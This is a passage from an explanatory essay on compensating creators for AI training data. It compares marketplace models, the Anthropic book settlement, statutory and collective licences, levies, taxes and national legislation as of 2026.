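Payment for training can also change how a marketplace treats the creators' own work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells pictures by two creators alongside AI pictures trained on their work. The model's rule for sharing AI revenue is inspired by Shutterstock's fund.

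In a dollar example of the model, 1,000 buyers have tastes spread evenly between the two creators' styles. The stronger creator's picture is worth $70 to a buyer whose taste it fits perfectly, and the weaker creator's is worth $40. Both are worth less the further they are from a buyer's taste. The AI's pictures are worth $55, the average of the two, to every buyer, because each buyer can ask for exactly what they want. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for the AI's. Creators get 30% of the price of their own pictures. If a creator's income does not cover the cost of staying, which is about $516 for the weaker one, they leave and take their training data with them.

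In the last column of the table, the platform must also pay the creators 30% of its AI revenue, split equally. The amounts come from Luo and colleagues' formulas, with the values they use for their charts.

| | Before AI | AI, training unpaid | AI, training paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | None sold | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
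| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | None | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

When the platform doesn't pay creators for AI training, it keeps all $55 from an AI picture but only $24.57 from a creator's. It therefore raises the creators' price to push buyers towards the AI. It stops at $35.10 because at any higher price the weaker creator would earn too little to stay, and the AI would get worse without her pictures.

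When AI training is paid for, the creator's share of the AI revenue covers her costs many times over, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of her pictures to $62.50, which is more than they are worth to anyone, so she sells none. She still earns almost 15 times as much as before.

Buyers lose because they either pay more for the creators' pictures or switch to AI pictures priced at the most they would be willing to pay. The platform also earns less than it would if it didn't pay creators, so in this example it would pay them only if the law required it. In other cases, where creators' costs are higher, it would choose to pay.

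Better AI widens the gap between paid and unpaid training. If the AI's pictures became worth $15 more and training was paid, the stronger creator too would lose all her sales, and each creator would receive $10,500. If training was unpaid, the platform would charge more for AI pictures, and the creators' price and sales would stay the same.

The result depends heavily on there being only two creators. Either one can damage the AI by leaving, so the platform lets an unpaid creator keep some sales. On a real site with hundreds of thousands of photographers, losing one would barely affect the AI, and the platform would have little reason to protect her sales whether or not it paid her. Payment would still raise her income, but her sales might end even without it.

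The result also depends on all creators charging the same price, since a weaker creator who could set her own might keep some buyers by charging less. It assumes, too, that the AI is easy to use. If getting the right picture took effort that a buyer valued at more than about $36, the weaker creator would regain some sales even with payment. The equal split also favours her, because she might get too little to stay if payments depended on how much each creator's work improved the AI.

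The mechanism works only if the same company sells both the creators' work and the AI's. Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do, but Anthropic does not set the price of novels. The model also leaves out how creators decide whether to make new work. A photographer who earned $7,631 from old pictures would have little reason to take new ones unless the payments depended on them, so under the incentive theory the public might get less new work for the money than her income suggests.

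### Who is left out

Thousands of authors found their books in the pirate libraries but not on the Anthropic list. Some had never registered their books, and others had relied on publishers who failed to. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to pay authors for books they should have registered. Authors whose books aren't listed can still sue Anthropic, but without timely registration they generally can't claim statutory damages, and few could afford to prove their actual losses. One objector said the settlement treated more than 40 books under a single registration as one work, which for 40 books comes to about $79 each.

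Licences favour large catalogues even more. A developer can license thousands of titles from HarperCollins with one contract, while negotiating with a single self-published novelist could easily cost more than the $5,000 the book might fetch.

Creators who signed away their rights get settlement money only if the new owner chooses to share it, which it has no legal duty to do. Wizards of the Coast owned about 400 Dungeons & Dragons works outright and could have kept the roughly $1.2 million due on them, but it is giving the money to the writers, according to Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026).

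Authors and publishers also disagree about who should be paid for old books. A publisher that stopped selling a novel years ago may still hold the rights because the author never asked for them back, and can then claim half of the payment. The Guild wants publishers to give up claims on books that have long been out of print. Faisal reports that many publishers are still disputing claims to these books, which delays payment to the authors.

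About 33,000 of the listed works had no claim, including those whose owners had opted out. Some of the other owners may have died or moved, although the administrator's notices apparently reached someone connected with 99.5% of the works. The money for unclaimed books goes to the owners who filed claims.

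## Payment schemes set by law

Private licences and settlements have mainly paid the owners of large catalogues and registered books. A legislature could get money to more creators by requiring AI companies to pay, whatever the courts decide in the dispute over training. In the most detailed economic comparison so far, a statutory licence performs best, although creators would earn almost nothing beyond the cost of producing the extra work it pays for.

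| Scheme | Who pays, and on what | Who receives | Can a creator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Developers, on AI sales | Owners, through a collecting body | No |
| Collective licence with opt-out | Developers, a negotiated fee | Owners who stay in | Yes |
| Levy | Companies that sell AI, on revenue | Owners, or a fund for creators | Depends on the design |
| "Learnright" | Developers, a market price for training | Owners who sell permission | Yes |
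| General tax | AI companies or their customers, on profits, sales or activity | Whoever the government funds | Depends on other laws |

### How each scheme would work

Under a statutory licence, any developer may train on any work in return for a fee that an authority sets. The Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson (2025) notes in *Generative AI* that US law already has statutory licences for some uses of music and for cable and satellite companies that retransmit broadcasts. Developers don't have to find owners or bargain with them, but the authority must set the fee with few comparable sales to guide it.

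The licence might also break the Berne Convention's three-step test, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. A licence limited to the copying involved in training is more likely to pass, but developers could still be sued whenever a model reproduced a memorised passage. A licence that also covered outputs would be harder to reconcile with the treaty.

Under a collective licence, a society negotiates for its members. Societies in Sweden, Britain and the United States have announced voluntary AI licences, but these cover only people who join. In the opt-out version, the law extends the society's deal to everyone with the same kind of work unless they object.

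Spain published a draft decree of this kind in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later because authors' organisations opposed it. The decree would have given developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out, but it did not specify how to remove the work from a finished model. Wolters Kluwer points out that a licence created by a single EU country could require payment only for works whose owners have opted out of the EU exception, because the exception already lets developers train on all other works for free. Those owners would then have to opt out again, this time from the licence, to refuse the use of their work.

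Many European countries have long charged a levy on devices and blank discs that people use for private copying, and share the money among copyright owners. In 1992 the United States imposed one on digital audio recorders. Computer companies had successfully lobbied to exclude hard drives, so the levy didn't cover the computers and MP3 players on which people later kept their music. An AI levy on chatbot subscriptions could fail in the same way if companies made chatbots free and sold advertising instead.

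Pasquale and Sun (2024), in *Consent and Compensation*, would pay the levy to owners whose works an AI provider had used without a licence, and let other owners opt out. This would require knowing which works each provider had used. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, would charge companies when they bring AI products to market, because he thinks demanding payment before training would hold back innovation. He would also drop the duties to respect opt-outs and list training materials. Companies could not avoid the charge by training abroad, but creators would lose control over the use of their work.

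*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes giving copyright holders a new exclusive right, the learnright, to license their work for AI training. This would settle by statute whether such training needs permission, which American courts are still arguing about. A clearinghouse or specialised brokers could sell the permissions, and auditors would check what companies had trained on, according to Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright*. But the right would go to copyright holders, so an author who had assigned the copyright to a publisher might get nothing. Developers could also avoid paying by training on text that is free to use, and their models could still compete with novelists.

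A general tax would avoid copyright altogether. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare taxes on companies' profits, on AI services and on specific activities such as electricity use. Tax offices already know how to collect such taxes, and a government could spend the money on grants for new work, which would help first-time novelists who have no old books to license. But AI revenue is hard to define when AI is one feature of ordinary software, companies could move their activity to places with lower taxes, and nothing would guarantee that the money reached artists.

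### What one levy would pay each creator

Suppose AI companies earn $50 billion a year from customers in one country, and the law imposes a 5% levy. The levy raises $2.5 billion, or $2.25 billion if administration takes 10%. Equal shares of the remainder would be as follows.

| Creators who qualify | Payment a year |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | $4,500 |
| 2 million | $1,125 |
| 20 million | $112.50 |
| 200 million | $11.25 |

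A payment of $1,125 is about 11% of what the median full-time US author earned from books in 2022. It would replace a little over half of the $2,000 a year that the novel in the earlier example lost to imitations. If a publisher took half, the author would keep about $560. If everyone who had ever posted a picture or a story qualified, checking a claim could easily cost more than paying it.

A scheme that paid for each new work would also have to exclude AI-made ones. Software is poor at detecting text from fine-tuned models, so some of the money would go to the competitors whose books had caused the losses.

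### Paying for new works

In his analysis for the European Parliament, the economist Christian Peukert distinguishes the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for the stock cannot enlarge it, because those works already exist. The economists who opposed the 1998 copyright extension made the same point about old books. But AI that learns only from old works goes out of date, so Peukert thinks policy should fund enough new work to keep AI current.

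His model gives the value of AI to users as

A = σ^γ × S × μ^m

where S is the stock and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The exponent γ, which he sets at 2.88, makes missing works reduce the value more than proportionally. The number μ is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to replace works that have gone stale, and it cannot exceed 1. The exponent m, set at 0.5, measures how much freshness matters. He assumes that 1.5% of the stock goes stale each month.

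Peukert takes the drop in new work from the study of Unsplash, the photo-sharing site that released pictures for AI training. Affected photographers cut their uploads by a further 21% after image generators became popular in August 2022. With μ at 0.79, AI loses about 11% of its value. The total benefit to society falls by about 21%, because worse AI attracts fewer users and is less useful to each of them.

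Peukert compares four policies. Under a free exception, developers use every work and pay nothing. An exception with an opt-out, similar to the present EU rule, also raises no money, and developers lose access to the works that are opted out. In a licensing market, developers need permission and both sides bargain over the royalty. A statutory licence opens every work to developers and charges them a set percentage of sales, which funds new works.

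He calibrated the model mainly with American data, including a survey that asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI. His results, in billions of dollars a year, are below. The royalty shares, and the users' benefit under the two exceptions, follow from his figures and formulas.

| Policy | Royalty as share of AI sales | Benefit to users | Creators' income after costs | Total benefit |
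|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | About half | 96.7 | 0.003 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | About 97% | 54.9 | 32.2 | 84.6 |
| Free exception | None | About 78 | None | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | None | About 72 | None | 73.9 |

The statutory licence does best because developers keep access to every work and users keep getting up-to-date AI. In the model, a royalty of half of sales roughly doubles the price of AI. But that price starts at only about 1% of what the keenest user would pay, so users lose little from the increase and gain much more from having up-to-date AI.

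Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but producing the additional works costs them nearly all of it, leaving $3 million in total. Peukert intends this surplus to be small, because a higher royalty would raise prices without making AI more up to date. His licence therefore passes the incentive test almost perfectly, but it does very little for a novelist who thinks AI companies owe her for her old books, or who cannot pay her rent.

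### What would reverse the ranking

The licence's advantage over a free exception depends on AI needing new human work. If AI needed none, the same formulas would put the free exception at about $101.5 billion, more than the licence. The exception has the higher value if m is below about 0.06. Peukert chose 0.5 by judgement and acknowledges that the right value is hard to estimate, may change as models improve and varies between fields. For example, news goes stale in days, while old novels may stay useful for decades.

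The evidence that creators are making fewer new works is also weak. The photographers on Unsplash may have withheld work rather than made less of it. The number of new ebooks without AI text rose slightly between 2022 and 2025. If creators are producing nearly as much as before, there is less lost output for a licence to restore.

The $2.2 billion cost is an illustration, not an estimate of what creators need. Peukert takes a figure of $1.14 for producing a song in 2011, adjusts it for inflation, and applies it to a stock of works. He sets the size of that stock equal to the value of AI instead of counting the works. If the true cost were about eight times as high, the licence would lose its advantage over a free exception.

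Its lead over the licensing market depends mainly on a different assumption, that creators have enough bargaining power to secure 97% of AI sales, which makes AI expensive. Actual licences have given creators far less power. With royalties near the statutory level, the two policies would come out about equal. Peukert explains that markets suffer from high bargaining costs and missing works, but his calibrated figures describe a market in which developers can use nearly everything. The totals also appear to subtract administrative costs twice, and correcting this would narrow the gap from $14.2 billion to about $11 billion.

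Peukert notes that weak competition between AI companies or expensive administration can push the best royalty towards zero. His 10% figure for administration is an average for 19 European collecting societies, mostly large ones for music and printed text. Tracing the owners of blog posts would probably cost more. AI companies' revenue has also grown very quickly since his calibration, so a much smaller percentage could now raise the same sum.

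In Luo and colleagues' model of a picture marketplace, required payment raises total benefit but leaves consumers worse off, because the platform charges more for creators' pictures and moves more buyers to AI pictures, which it prices at the most they would pay. Payment does not improve the AI in this model, whereas in Peukert's it buys newer works that make the AI better. Whether users should welcome a compulsory payment depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

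An authority that adopted the licence would have to guess the royalty. Peukert calculates that setting it slightly too high does little damage, while setting it too low directly reduces the supply of new work, so he recommends erring on the high side.

### Whether anyone could run a collective licence

Samuelson doubts that a collective licence for AI is feasible, according to RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024). She said that earlier collective licences each covered a particular kind of work and a particular use. AI developers use every kind of work, and she does not think training exploits a work's expression the way those earlier uses did.

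In her 2025 talk she added practical objections. A developer might need permission from nearly everyone who has posted on the internet, and records of who owns what are incomplete. Publishers and authors may both claim the training rights under contracts that never mentioned training. Outside music, the United States lacks collecting societies with enough members to license on this scale. Owners who set prices together might need an exemption from competition law. She suspects the scheme would cost more to run than it paid out, particularly since nobody knows how much each work contributes to a model.

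Google and the Authors Guild agreed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to millions of scanned books. Copyright owners would have received $60 a book and 63% of the later revenue, but a court refused to approve it. The Copyright Office then proposed a collective licence for digitised books, and the overwhelming majority of responses were negative.

People who run or support collective licensing reply that collecting societies exist to solve this problem. In Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026), Gervais and Finlay argue that pooling rights spares users from negotiating with every owner. The Center sells such licences, so it has a financial interest in this argument. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris also favour collective licensing in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (2025). In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is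 Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025), Stratton rejects developers' claim that licensing is impossible. Companies worldwide signed more than 79 AI licences between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study that Wolters Kluwer cites.

Those deals show that developers can license large catalogues, which Samuelson does not deny. The Anthropic settlement is stronger evidence against her view, at least for books, because owners claimed more than 90% of the listed titles. However, those titles were easy to trace because they had registrations and standard identifying numbers. A payment scheme looks feasible for published books and recorded music, but probably not for everything on the web.

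### Creators who want to say no

Many creators object to compulsory licensing even if it pays well, because they want to decide whether AI uses their work at all. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that consent must come before payment. They work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a great deal of music and film. They also think opting out fails in practice, partly because some web crawlers ignore instructions to stay away.

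They would instead have software check each request against conditions that creators set. A singer might allow an AI to imitate her for a private birthday song but not for an advertisement. This would give her more choice than a single yes or no to training. But users could probably get around the check in the same ways they get around today's blocks on artists' names.

Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the harm to everyone who uses AI. In the large image dataset he draws on, about 2% of owners opted out and only 0.07% opted in. Stock-photo sites accounted for many of the opt-outs, so the remaining pictures were less representative. A compulsory licence would avoid this. He estimates that letting owners use their full bargaining power would cost society $35 billion a year compared with the statutory licence.

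His argument is persuasive if only the total benefit matters. But a film studio could use the same reasoning to demand a compulsory licence for any novel it wanted to adapt, and few people would accept that a popular adaptation removes the novelist's right to refuse. For creators who object on principle, a collective licence with an easy opt-out is a better compromise. It would leave out some works, but it would pay the creators who stayed in.

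### Cost and delay for developers

Supporters of AI developers argue that licensing cannot cover the amount of text developers need. An essay in ProMarket points out that the leading language models learn from trillions of tokens of web text, and concludes that "Licensing does not scale." The International Center for Law & Economics argues that negotiating with each owner separately would cost far too much. It accepts that collective licences could reduce this cost but sees significant hurdles with these too.

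These arguments count against a learnright much more than against a levy or a statutory licence, neither of which requires a developer to negotiate before training. A charge on sales also costs a start-up nothing until it has customers. Samuelson worries that large companies might welcome a licensing requirement because it would keep smaller rivals out. A percentage of sales would reduce that risk, but a large minimum fee or a demanding audit would bring it back.

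A legislature could also limit the licence to cases where it would do some good. Fagan (2026) would use a standard licence only where owners are likely to withdraw valuable material, the loss would make models worse and reduce social welfare, and voluntary bargaining would not prevent it. News archives might meet these conditions, but novels might not. If courts continue to treat buying and scanning books as fair use, novelists would have no practical way to withdraw their work.

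### Whether copyright is the wrong tool

Some critics want creators to have more money, but not through copyright law. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that expanding copyright would probably enrich the usual intermediaries, who might not share the money with artists. It adds that the expansion would favour those who can afford long lawsuits, and would pay the writers of training texts but not the workers who label the data. The essay mentions taxes, culture funds and a universal basic income as alternatives.

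This criticism fits the evidence on dilution, because a copyright licence pays only creators whose works were in the training data. A culture fund could help anyone who loses sales to AI, including beginners, who have the fewest works to license.

Defenders of copyright-based payments can reply that royalties, unlike a fund, do not need officials to choose which artists deserve support. Peukert similarly argues that grants and prizes require sustained public budgets and detailed information, whereas a royalty rises automatically with AI sales. A government could combine the two approaches by reserving a levy on AI sales for creators and dividing it by need or by new work, but it would still have to protect the money from later budget cuts.

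### Where the law stood in late 2026

On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution that favours negotiated licences. Parliament asked the European Commission to help each creative sector reach voluntary collective agreements and to propose full disclosure of training data. If a developer failed to disclose, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. Parliament also wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. The resolution is not law, and it does not adopt the statutory licence that Peukert recommended to Parliament's legal affairs committee three months earlier.

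The British government consulted on whether AI developers should be allowed to train on copyrighted works without permission, and published a report and an impact assessment in March 2026. The assessment acknowledges that most known licences are between large owners and large AI companies, and that a concentrated AI market can weaken owners' bargaining position. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the assessment offers no remedy.

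Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for data mining in October 2025 and asked an advisory group to consider paid collective licensing. The dispute continued in April 2026, when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation ran a headline, reposted by the blogger Kip Currier, about Anthropic's boss making a "big call on Australian copyright as artists say pay up".

India's proposal is the closest to Peukert's. In December 2025 a government committee recommended a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access. Owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect a share of AI revenue for them. Indian law has no general fair use rule, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to assume they may not mine protected works without a licence. A mandatory licence could therefore give Indian creators income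 without requiring developers to ask each of them for permission.

In the United States, the main copyright bills, the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, would help copyright owners learn whether developers had used their works, but neither sets a payment. Because both are written for owners, they would not help many authors who have signed their copyrights away. In September, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation. The law professor Matthew Sag thinks the statement is mostly right, and he also argues that collective payment schemes cannot work at internet scale.

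An American AI tax might be easier to enact than a copyright licence, because Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority and avoid a filibuster. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI firms, payable in company stock, and put the stock in a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental costs, but neither fund is specifically for artists.

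Completed AI training remains the hardest case for legislators. *Governing Copyright Responsibly* found no generally applicable, binding remedy for it in the laws and proposals it examined. Even if a novelist's country adopted a licence for future training, she would still depend on a lawsuit or a settlement if her book was used to train a model in 2023.
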